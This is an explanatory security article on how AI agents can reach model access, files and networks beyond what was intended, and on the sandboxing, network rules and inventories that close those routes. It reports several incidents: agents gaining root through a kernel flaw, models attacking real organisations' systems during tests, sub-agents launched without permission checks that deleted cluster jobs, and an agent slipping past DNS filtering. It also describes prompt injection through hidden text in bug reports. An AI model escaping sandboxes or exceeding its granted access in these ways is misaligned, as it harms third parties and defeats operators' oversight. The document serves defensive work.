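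A flaw in the Linux kernel of Cowork's virtual machine let an ordinary user there become root. The virtual machine also had a writable mount that gave it access to the Mac's files. Only root in the virtual machine could use this mount, so the kernel flaw removed the only barrier. The agent could then reach everything the logged-in Mac user could, including cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other computers.

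Cowork kept the user's Claude login out of its virtual machine, but this did not protect the cloud credentials that other tools had saved in ordinary files. If any of these credentials gave access to hosted models, the agent could have used the models at the user's expense.

An up-to-date kernel would have stopped this by keeping the agent from becoming root. TechRadar reports that the kernel flaw had a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and that a fix had been available since mid-June, about five weeks before the disclosure. Mounting only the connected folder would also have been enough on its own, because root would have had nothing else to read. The narrower mount is the better long-term fix because it will still work when somebody finds the next kernel flaw.

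Late updates were also a problem at OpenAI. On the same day, 19 July, agents there used a publicly known kernel flaw to gain root access to the machine running one of the package service's containers.

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version of Cowork ran on Anthropic's servers by default, which keeps the agent away from the Mac's files. The researchers estimate that the weakness exposed about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally. Oren Yomtov, who led the work, stresses that the agent reached the files "with no permission prompt anywhere".

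Their criticism of the mount seems fair, because Anthropic chose to share so much of the Mac with the virtual machine, even though it didn't write the faulty kernel code. Moving to the cloud protects users who accept the default, but those who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they change its configuration. The Next Web lists several changes, including limits on which files the virtual machine can share. A simpler precaution is to run Cowork from a separate Mac account that has no cloud logins, because the agent can reach only what that account can.

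## How do agent tools pass on the model access they hold?

A tool can pass on model access while working as its developers intended, whereas an agent that escalates its privileges on a shared machine needs a mistake in the settings or a flaw in the software. Suppose a company gives its coding agents a tool that summarises long documents. The tool runs outside the sandbox and calls a model with its own key. A program in the sandbox then sends the tool an unrelated question in place of a document, and the tool returns the model's answer. The program gets this answer without stealing a key or breaking into anything, and the provider's records show an ordinary request from the summarising tool.

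Agent tools that pass on their model access are another case of the confused deputy problem. How much the caller gains depends on how freely it can choose the model's input and how much of the output it gets back. A tool that accepts any text and returns the full answer is almost as useful as an API key. A tool that sorts bug reports into five categories and returns only the category's name is nearly useless to someone who wants free inference, even if it calls the same model. Its developer only has to ensure that it never returns anything except one of the five names.

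Sharing access through a tool is often still sensible, because the alternative is to give every program its own key, and each extra key is one more that can leak. Four common arrangements differ in who can use the shared access and who approves it:

| Arrangement | Who holds the access | Who can ask for it | What approval applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP sampling | The user's agent software | Connected tool servers, if the software supports sampling | The specification recommends letting the user refuse each request |
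| Editor extensions | The editor, through the user's subscription | Extensions the user has accepted, and others that call them | Usually once for each extension |
| Build jobs | The job's automatic token | Every step in the job | Review of changes to the build file, if the team requires it |
| Local model servers | The server | Usually any program on the machine | Usually none |

### Sampling in the Model Context Protocol

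In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. The client sends tool requests to the server, for example to search a database. A feature called sampling also lets the server send a prompt to the client, which passes it to a model and returns the output. A database server can then offer summaries of search results without users having to supply a model key. The client chooses the model, and the client's user pays for the model's use.

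The server may run on another company's machines, and its author can change what it does after the user connects. With sampling, it can request output on any subject, including work for somebody else. If the client doesn't show these requests, the user may notice only a larger bill.

The protocol's November 2025 specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a sampling request. It also recommends that clients limit the rate of requests, let the user read and edit the prompt, and show the user the output before the server receives it. None of this is required, so a client that approves every request automatically can still follow the protocol.

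The same version lets a server supply tools for the model to use while it answers, if the client supports this. The server can then run an agent loop on the user's account. Each round of the loop is a new request, so a user who reviews every request may have to answer dozens of prompts for one task. The specification recommends limiting the number of rounds.

The simplest protection is to leave sampling off. A client declares whether it supports sampling when it connects, and can refuse any request if it doesn't. An operator who needs sampling for one server can allow it only there, with a cheap model and a small budget. The server can suggest a model, but the client makes the final choice. The client should keep material from the user's other conversations out of the prompt, since the server receives the answer.

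### Editors, build jobs and local servers

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets extensions (add-ons, often from outside developers) use the models that come with a user's GitHub Copilot subscription. For example, the developer of an extension that describes code changes doesn't have to run a model service or ask users for keys. The editor asks the user for consent before an extension uses these models, and it can show how many requests each extension has sent.

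The user consents to the extension once, and that consent covers whatever it does later. Extensions can offer commands for other extensions to run. If the description-writing extension has a command that takes any text and returns the model's answer, an extension the user never approved can use that command to query the model. The editor would then attribute those requests to the approved extension. The extension's developer can prevent this by having the command read the code changes itself instead of accepting text from its caller. Companies can also restrict which extensions their staff install. This protects against malicious extensions better than the consent prompt does, because an installed extension has the editor's permissions and can read any key files the editor can.

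GitHub's build system gives each job an automatic token that stops working when the job ends. In 2025 GitHub added a permission that lets jobs use this token to call hosted models, so a job can summarise new bug reports without a stored model key that could leak. However, every step in the job can obtain the token, including outside components that the team added for another purpose. Builds run unattended, so nobody approves individual calls. A person reviewing the build file may also overlook the permission, because GitHub classes it as "read" access even though using it consumes the account's allowance.

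An agent that can start build jobs may also be able to use the jobs' model access. Goel warns that a chain of such jobs can also bypass the approvals normally required before a deployment. A team can protect this access by granting it only to the job that needs it and running tests and other unchecked code in separate jobs. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the build file without a person's review.

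Some developers run open models on their own computers with software such as Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests from any program on the machine without a key. If the model is small and public, the main harm is that the computer slows down, although no provider's classifiers monitor the model's use. The risk is greater when the owner has signed in to Ollama's cloud service, because the local server can then forward requests for larger hosted models under the owner's account. A program without a key can therefore use up the owner's allowance.

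A container normally has its own local address, so code inside it can't reach the host's model server unless the operator connects the two. If agents have to share the machine's network, the operator can block direct connections to the server and route requests through a proxy that checks session tokens. Developers sometimes open the server to their whole network to use it from a second computer. This gives every other device on the network the same access, so they should add a login first.

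### Tests of inherited permissions

Two papers from 2026 test agents that hold more permissions than their tasks require. Both examine how a caller or a hidden instruction can use an agent's permissions, but neither measures unintended inference.

Goel ran four experiments, including the one described earlier with secrets in an agent's environment. Each put the same agent in a different situation, ten times without protection and ten times with a simple safeguard against the problem being tested, for a total of 80 runs. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its intended task, for instance by reading a secret or using a privileged tool it didn't need.

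| Situation | Measure | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has a shell but only needs to read and write files | Allow only the necessary tools | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 |
| Files in the project contain hidden instructions | Filter the text | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| The environment contains secrets | Remove them | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
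| A pipeline script sends out secrets | Check the script against a policy | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |

The text filter did worst because instructions within relevant material are hard to tell apart from the rest of it. It also added about 54 minutes, mostly because the agent kept retrying after the filter removed something. Removing the unnecessary tools or secrets worked better and added less than 40 seconds. The policy check saved about three and a half minutes because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

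Ten safe runs don't prove that a measure always works. If an agent still misbehaved in 26 percent of runs, all ten would be safe about one time in 20. Goel also matched each measure to a known problem, which an operator can't always do. The results support removing unneeded permissions but don't give a reliable failure rate for doing so.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) covers real products. The team at IBM Research carried out test attacks on two unnamed proprietary agent systems in 2025 and reviewed the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026.

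One of the proprietary systems analysed bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. It started work when a developer tagged a report, and the team that built it regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But strangers could write the reports and include instructions that the agent read but the developer's screen did not show. A developer who tagged such a report unknowingly let a stranger use the agent's permissions.

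The testers influenced the proposed repairs and ran their own programs on the servers that hosted the assistant. The assistant's list of permitted commands didn't prevent this, because some of those commands could start other programs. The servers also had access to stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The models ran on separate, isolated machines, and the paper reports no intrusion there. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all agent-run code as untrusted by running it under an unprivileged account and allowing outgoing connections only to approved destinations.

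The company's monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service. Misuse of a model through a tool can be hard to detect for the same reason. If the summarising tool logs only its own calls to the model, a stranger's questions look like the tool's normal work. Recording which program or person made the original request would let an investigator distinguish the stranger's requests from the tool's own.

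The other proprietary system let customers build chatbots with tools that could run code. Its developers had set few restrictions because they expected customers to add their own before deploying a chatbot. A debugging feature let customers run their tools directly, so a model's refusal couldn't stop harmful code. The environment contained certificates and the addresses of internal services, and it kept files between sessions, which could have let one customer read another's data.

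Both systems had gone through company development and review processes, so the findings suggest that such processes are not enough to prevent these weaknesses. The findings don't show how common the weaknesses are, because two systems are a small sample and the paper gives no success rates. The testers had the bug-report assistant's source code. They say this only made the work faster, and that a determined outsider could have inferred much of the same information.

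### Sub-agents that inherit permissions

Many harnesses let a main agent start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Each sub-agent makes its own model calls, often with the main agent's credentials. Suppose every agent can start five more, down to three levels below the main agent. One user request could then produce 5 + 25 + 125, or 155, sub-agents. If each of the 156 agents, including the main one, had its own budget of $25, a run that the operator expected to cost at most $25 could cost $3,900. The launcher should instead divide one budget among all the agents in a run, and no sub-agent should get a permission that its parent lacks.

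Sub-agents can also end up with fewer restrictions than anyone intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start its sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One of the sub-agents then deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks submitted to the cluster). Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, did not cover the main agent or the sub-agents.

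Anthropic found the sub-agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company can't confirm it without a record of what the agent did and why. The lack of a record also makes it hard to know what else the sub-agents did before anyone noticed, though the cluster's own records may show part of it. The employee's access to the model was legitimate, but agents were now using it with no permission checks and no monitoring.

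If Anthropic is right about the mistake, the incident doesn't count as misalignment under its own definition, which excludes honest errors. Mowshowitz relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model can cause a misaligned outcome just by being careless when it starts sub-agents. Protections against this shouldn't depend on the model's motives. A launcher that blocks any sub-agent without permission checks would work whether the agent starting it was careless or scheming.

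Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being skipped. In its August report, the company said that its offline monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters, and that it was working to improve this. The new controls make a repeat less likely, but Anthropic needs wider monitoring to find out what happened if an agent makes a different mistake.

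In this case, the agent's old standing instructions determined what its sub-agents could do, although people tend to treat such instructions as advice about how to work. For other operators too, it is safer to put permissions in settings that the launcher enforces and the agent can't change, and to review old instructions whenever the agent gets access to a new system.

### Asking a person, or limiting each tool

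An operator can ask a person to approve what a tool does with its model access, or give each tool a separate token that covers only its own work. Goel rates human approval high for security but low for autonomy, with long delays. Limited tokens rate medium to high for security and medium for autonomy, with short to medium delays. These ratings are Goel's judgment, since the experiment tested neither remedy.

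A person can notice that a request is strange even if no rule forbids it, and would probably refuse a request from a database server for a long essay. But this works only if the person sees the whole request and has time to read it, and people who get many prompts tend to approve them out of habit. If a tool makes 200 model calls in a task and each review takes 15 seconds, the reviews take 50 minutes. Reviewing each call may be acceptable for a few calls to a restricted model, but not for routine summaries.

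The summarising tool could have a separate permission that allows one inexpensive model and a budget of five dollars a day, without file storage or web search. Misuse of the tool could then cost no more than that budget, and nobody would have to wait for approval. A question disguised as a document would still get through, so some misuse will continue within the limit. The tool's developer can reduce this misuse by restricting what the tool accepts and returns.

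Limited permissions take work to set up and maintain. For example, twelve tools with four limits each have 48 settings, which somebody has to update when the tools change. Eykholt and colleagues found this problem in OpenClaw, whose rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, with a complicated order of precedence. Users may misunderstand the rules or loosen them to get their work done. An automated audit can miss the resulting mistakes because each rule is valid, even if it isn't what the user meant.

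For tools that serve many people, the permission should also depend on who is asking. In Goel's example, a company assistant has access to all the company's source code, so an employee who can't open a project directly can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. An assistant with access to a restricted model could pass on that access in the same way. Goel's remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which lets the assistant do only what the requester may do. The token identifies whose authority the assistant is using, which Hardy's compiler could not do. However, this approach requires a system for managing the tokens and leaves the agent less able to work independently.

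Limits matter more as agents receive more access. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access has since become routine. It distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage a failure could do, and says the potential damage keeps growing. Approval mainly makes a failure less likely, while a budget or a restricted choice of model limits the damage even when a person approves the wrong thing.

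Most operators should therefore give tools limited permissions for routine work and have a tool ask a person only when it needs more, such as a larger budget or a restricted model. The person then sees few prompts, and each concerns a real change in what the tool can do. An unattended build job may have nobody to ask, so it should stop at its limit until someone is available to decide.

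## Which routes do containers, virtual machines and network rules close?

A budget on a tool limits only the requests that go through that tool. A program can bypass it, for instance by reading a key on the host computer or connecting directly to a model provider. To prevent this, an operator needs to isolate the agent's code with a sandbox, which separates it from the machine that runs it, and network rules, which control what it can contact. A stronger sandbox mainly protects the machine, so network rules do more to limit model access.

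### Six types of isolation

To open a file or make a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. Types of isolation differ mainly in which software handles these calls. The Stack, a technology news site, reports on a July 2026 talk in which OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared several types by what an attacker would have to defeat.

The lightest type is a process sandbox. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, but the operating system blocks their access to certain files and network destinations. This barely slows them down. However, the commands still call the host's kernel directly, so a flaw in the kernel could let them escape.

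A container gives its programs their own view of the files, the network and other running programs. The operator can also cap their memory and block system calls they don't need. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. But a container shares the host's kernel, and how well it isolates programs depends heavily on its settings. In SandboxEscapeBench, models solved tasks involving configuration mistakes far more easily than tasks involving kernel flaws.

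gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, answers most of a container's system calls itself. Malicious code would have to exploit a flaw in gVisor first, and then probably a second one in the host's kernel. Calculations run at normal speed, but Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long and that work with many file openings can be 10 to 200 times slower. This can matter for coding agents, because installing packages and building software involve many small files.

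A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that becomes root there controls only the simulated computer. To break out, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or in the simulated disks and network cards. A full virtual machine simulates many of the devices in an ordinary computer. A small one, or microVM, leaves most of them out, so an attacker has fewer places to find a flaw. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under an eighth of a second.

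Bhardwaj favoured microVMs for OpenAI's sandboxes, though he didn't claim that escape was impossible. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, since its security depends on the quality of the hypervisor and the simulated devices.

An air-gapped system is physically disconnected from all outside networks. Code on it can get data out only if someone carries the data or has overlooked a connection.

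| Isolation | Shared with the host | Network connection to a model | Key stored on the host | Tool with its own model access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | Kernel and permitted files | Open to permitted destinations | Protected if the rules cover the file and the kernel holds | Open if the sandbox may call the tool |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | Open unless the operator restricts the network | Protected if nobody mounts the file and the kernel holds | Open if the sandbox may call the tool |
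| gVisor | Limited use of the kernel, mounted folders | Open unless the operator restricts the network | Attacker needs a flaw in gVisor and usually another in the kernel | Open if the sandbox may call the tool |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and a few simulated devices | Open through any link the operator adds | Attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a device | Open if the sandbox may call the tool |
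| Full virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, more devices and often folders | Open through any link the operator adds | As for a small one, with more devices to attack | Open if the sandbox may call the tool |
| Disconnected system | Nothing outside the isolated machines | Only to a model on the isolated machines | Protected if the key is elsewhere | Only for tools on the isolated machines |

None of the six protects a key that is already inside the sandbox. On a disconnected system, code can still read the key but can't use it to call an outside model.

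### Why the permitted connection stays open

Suppose the agent installs a package that requests an essay from the inference proxy. From a container, the package might send its request over an internal network. In the Firecracker layout that Anthropic describes, the virtual machine has no external network interface, so the request travels through a private channel to the host. Either way, it reaches the same proxy, which adds the key and returns the essay. A stronger kernel or hypervisor wouldn't prevent this, because the package doesn't attack either one.

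A strong sandbox still supports the other protections, because the proxy often runs on the host and code that escaped might be able to read the proxy's key or turn off its checks. In the earlier example of four researchers and an agent, a separate virtual machine with no shared folders would have closed most of the paths to David's key, but it would not have reduced what the agent could do with its own session token.

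*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme for comparing sandboxes, says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, and calls this "a false sense of security". It offers no survey to show how common the setup is, but the criticism is sound. The Stack points out that even OpenAI, which had put a lot of work into its microVMs, had a weak point in the package service it had deliberately connected to them.

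### Network rules for direct and indirect connections

The safest starting point is to block every connection, then allow only those the task needs. For cloud sandboxes, Anthropic suggests a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy. The company also blocks all outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

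The firewall has to be outside the sandbox, because even harmless programs can ignore a proxy setting inside it. Node.js, which many developers use to run JavaScript, has a standard function for web requests that ignores the setting by default. If the firewall allows connections only to the proxy, a program that ignores the setting fails to connect.

Many proxies check only the website name that a program supplies and don't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code may then be able to reach a different site under an approved name. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this, but the operator has to install the proxy's certificate in every sandbox and keep it up to date.

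Name lookups are an easily overlooked route out of a sandbox. Before a program connects to a website, it normally gets the site's numerical address from a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver. A resolver that accepts any name forwards the request to servers elsewhere on the internet, some of which strangers control, so lookups can carry small amounts of data in both directions. An operator can restrict the resolver to a list of approved names. If the sandbox's only connection is to a proxy, the operator can remove the resolver and let the proxy look up the names.

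Cloud metadata services issue tokens for a machine's identity. They use an internal address, so requests to them never reach a firewall at the edge of the network. The operator has to block those requests with a separate rule on the machine itself.

A permitted service can have connections that the sandbox lacks. If a sandbox can contact a package service that has internet access, anyone who takes control of the service from the sandbox gains that access too. OpenAI calls this transitive access and prohibited it for high-risk workloads after the July intrusion. Those workloads can now use only a stored copy of internet material, and only where a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services they can reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

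Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's sandboxes hadn't needed a live package service. A person or another agent outside the sandbox could have fetched the packages and put them in a read-only folder. The agent would then have no package service to attack, but it would have to wait whenever it needed a package that nobody had anticipated. That delay is probably acceptable for an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks.

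The inference proxy needs similar limits on its own connections. It only has to contact the model provider and perhaps a server that stores its logs. With these limits, an attacker who took over the proxy could still use the account key to call the model, but would find it harder to send the key or the agents' conversations elsewhere.

Internal services often have weak login checks because their developers expected only trusted callers. Once a sandbox can contact one, unchecked code can call it, so the operator should secure it as carefully as a service on the public internet. Anthropic gives the same advice about programs that accept connections only from the computer they run on, such as a local model server without a login. Anthropic also now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

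### Three products and three levels of isolation

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation in each of its main agent products, depending partly on how well the typical user can supervise the agent. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for that session. The code cannot reach the user's own computer or saved keys. According to Anthropic, this isolation mainly serves to protect the company's systems and keep customers' data separate.

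Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it can find much more. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, a problem known as approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a careful user would have approved the same share if that many requests were harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how many approvals were mistakes.

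Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets commands read files and change files within the project, but blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 percent, which makes careful review more realistic. The network block works even when the user isn't paying attention.

Commands in the sandbox can still read files, so they may be able to find a saved model key. They can't use it to call the provider while the network is closed, but they could copy it into a project file that the developer later publishes. The user therefore needs to block access to key files separately.

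Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which actions to approve. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent tried five such actions and the misses were independent, there would be about a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.83⁵) that at least one got through. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

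Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a full virtual machine whose limits don't depend on the user's approval. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if the agent gained root access. Neither can protect files that the virtual machine is allowed to read, which is why the wide folder access in the SharedRoot case did so much damage.

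The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. Anthropic has also moved MCP servers installed on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there. If one of these servers holds a model key, the virtual machine doesn't limit how the server uses the key.

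### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

A default block gives no protection if somebody leaves it off. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were run with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and each model had to find hidden text on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

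Anthropic's models did not need to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. The news site Axios corrected its report, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to attribute the access to a misunderstanding. A stronger virtual machine would not have stopped the traffic, because it left through a connection that was already open.

Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It says a model could have obtained internet access in each of the 141,006 runs. Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that models had such access 141,006 times. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

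The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three separate incidents. An operator can't use a model's judgement as a network control, particularly after giving the model false information about its network.

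In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it described them as both and admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". That layer was the configuration of the test environment, so one wrong setting was enough to cause the incidents. Checking the internet connection before each test would probably have caught the error, and live monitoring could have stopped the runs early.

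### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic set out isolation rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and may connect only to the model's own API. The API keys must stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator should verify all of this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task. Anthropic follows the same rules internally, but doesn't apply them to customers who use models with normal safeguards.

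The check before every evaluation is the most useful change, since the July incidents began with a wrong assumption that nobody had tested. The check also takes little work compared with an evaluation that may involve thousands of runs.

The rules still leave the sandbox with a route to a model, because the agent needs one. Anthropic doesn't specify which API functions should remain available. An evaluator could follow every isolation rule and still let the model use the provider's web search, which would repeat the problem Prime Intellect reported the same month. The rules work better with a proxy that also checks the content of each request.

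Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It reviewed recent internal evaluations that had used its sandbox software and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still correcting these mistakes at the end of August.

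### OpenAI's response to the September incident

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The operator had to close the network path because the chatbot was a public service, and hiding OpenAI's own keys could not have prevented the agent from reaching it.

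OpenAI had argued that the training was safe, assuming that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The monitoring did produce an alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and run more security tests. It decided not to resume training the model involved. It also restricted name lookups to an approved list and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, Business Standard reports.

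In its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had already described two layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Perhaps this training task didn't count as high-risk, or its environment didn't have the new layers yet.

Two layers help most when they don't share a cause of failure. If each has a gap in one of every hundred setups and the gaps are independent, both fail together in one of every 10,000. But if both gaps come from the same faulty list of permitted destinations, copied into each layer, both fail together in one of every hundred. So it is worth having different people configure the two layers, or at least using different software for each.

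### Full disconnection or better configuration?

OpenAI's July intrusion led some security experts to call for complete disconnection in dangerous tests. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at a research unit of the security company Sophos, as saying that such models belong in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Keirstead made a similar point to The Stack, saying that high-security tests commonly use a hardware data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

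*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, takes the opposing view. He argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". Coder sells software for running development environments, so it has an interest in the question. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also puts some of the blame on the operator. He told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations, though he didn't say that better configuration would be enough.

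Physically disconnecting the machines from the internet rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as leaving a connection open by accident. But an agent has to exchange messages with its model at every step, so the model must run on the isolated machines too. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can't sit between the agent and its model because each request needs an answer. It could still carry packages in or test results out.

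The developer therefore needs expensive hardware to run the model inside the isolated system. An outside evaluator would also need a copy of the model's weights, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Evaluators could instead work at the developer's site, but this is inconvenient and may make them less independent.

Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet also makes some tests less realistic. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access in the exercise described earlier so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. The institute limited the agents to attacking a simulated network but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use the internet, and it considers this lack of guidance a possible cause of their unauthorised actions. An evaluator can make an offline test more realistic by storing the necessary tools and web pages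 in advance, but then can't measure how an agent searches for something nobody expected.

A configured sandbox is cheaper and more flexible, but every important setting has to be right in every run. In July, Anthropic's evaluation failed because one setting was wrong. OpenAI's case fits the chief executive's argument less well, because the agents used a previously unreported flaw in the package service. No setting would have repaired the flaw, although tighter network rules could have limited what the agents reached through it.

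An air gap seems justified for a very capable model without safeguards when the developer already has the weights and the test doesn't need the live internet. It isn't justified for most coding agents, but an operator can get much of the benefit by running the harness outside the sandbox and giving the sandbox no network connection. This isn't an air gap, because the harness exchanges text with the sandbox and could have flaws, but the operator has far fewer settings to get wrong.

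### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Claims that a sandbox is "properly configured" are hard to compare without a common standard. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes one with seven layers of defence:

1. Compute isolation, or what separates the agent from the host.
2. Resource limits, such as a cap on memory.
3. The files the agent can read, change or delete.
4. The network destinations it can contact.
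5. The credentials it can see or send out.
6. Limits on destructive actions.
7. Records of what the agent did.

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. Zero means no protection, and 1 means a program can ignore the rule. At 2, software enforces the rule, and at 3 the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo this while the program runs. A score of 4 means the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how precisely the operator can set the limits, and labels record which systems the product runs on.

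The scheme also has rules for particular threats. As TechRadar explains, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The scores for E2B, a sandbox service that uses Firecracker, show how this works. So do those for Warden, a control tool that an operator can add to it:

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
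| Compute isolation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |

E2B has the highest possible score for compute isolation but fails the data theft rule, because an agent can freely read keys in its environment variables. Claude Code's local sandbox fails for the same reason, with scores of 3 for files and network but 1 for credentials. E2B passes when combined with Warden.

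The combined score takes the higher number at each layer, which may be too generous because it assumes that both products cover the same traffic and files. If a credential proxy covers only the agent's shell and another program can bypass it, the score overstates the protection. A product's score also doesn't describe a particular company's installation, where somebody may have mounted the wrong folder.

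Coder's chief executive supports the scheme but identifies two gaps. It has no layer for responding after containment fails, such as by shutting down automatically or replacing keys. It also scores whether records exist, but not how quickly an alert reaches a person. He suggests that in the Hugging Face intrusion, it took days for anyone to notice a problem. The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from documentation instead of hands-on tests. When he tried to score OpenAI's evaluation sandbox from its public disclosures, he found that most of the information he needed was missing, according to TechRadar. That missing information weakens his claim that a proper configuration would have changed the outcome.

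The scheme's network layer concerns which services the sandbox can contact, but none of the seven layers is devoted to what those services can do on the sandbox's behalf. A sandbox that can reach only a model API could therefore score well on network protection even if the API also offers web search and file storage.

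## How can an operator find a route, or notice that one is being used?

Several of the failures described so far happened because the actual installation differed from its documentation. For example, someone had left a connection open, or a classifier wasn't running. Before a run, an operator can look for such differences by listing the identities that can call a model and testing the sandbox's connections. During the run, the operator can use logs and alerts to spot unexpected calls. Afterwards, the operator can search the records for anything the alerts missed.

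### Listing the identities that can call a model

An operator can't recognise an unintended caller without knowing which callers are supposed to exist. An inventory should cover every identity that can call a model, including API keys, cloud machines with permission to use hosted models, tokens issued automatically to build jobs, and tools that hold their own keys. For each identity, it should list who is responsible for it, where its credential is stored, which models and functions it can use, how much it may spend, when it expires, and whether safeguards and logging cover its calls.

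The provider's account page normally lists the keys a company has created, including forgotten ones, but not where people have copied them. Searching the company's machines and sandboxes can find the copies, along with keys from other accounts, such as a developer's personal one. This search covers only the machines the company knows about. Using a separate key for each purpose, as Microsoft recommends for build workflows, also helps the operator notice copying. If the key for the nightly tests is used at noon, the operator knows that somebody has either copied it or changed the schedule.

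Suppose the company with the booking site searches both ways. It finds the proxy's account key, the key of a tool that summarises documents, a build machine whose cloud identity can call every hosted model, and a test key that a former employee created. The proxy and the tool need their keys. The build machine only runs ordinary tests, so the company removes its permission to call models. Nobody knows what the test key is for, so the company revokes it. This may break a forgotten but legitimate program, but the company would then learn what was using the key.

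The inventory should also include connections that nobody suspects. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on the vendors' connection, which was permitted. An inventory with a column for safeguards would have given someone a reason to check that connection.

Removing old systems keeps the inventory manageable. METR has shut down old infrastructure that gave attackers more places to try, and Anthropic has retired shared internal services and outdated configurations.

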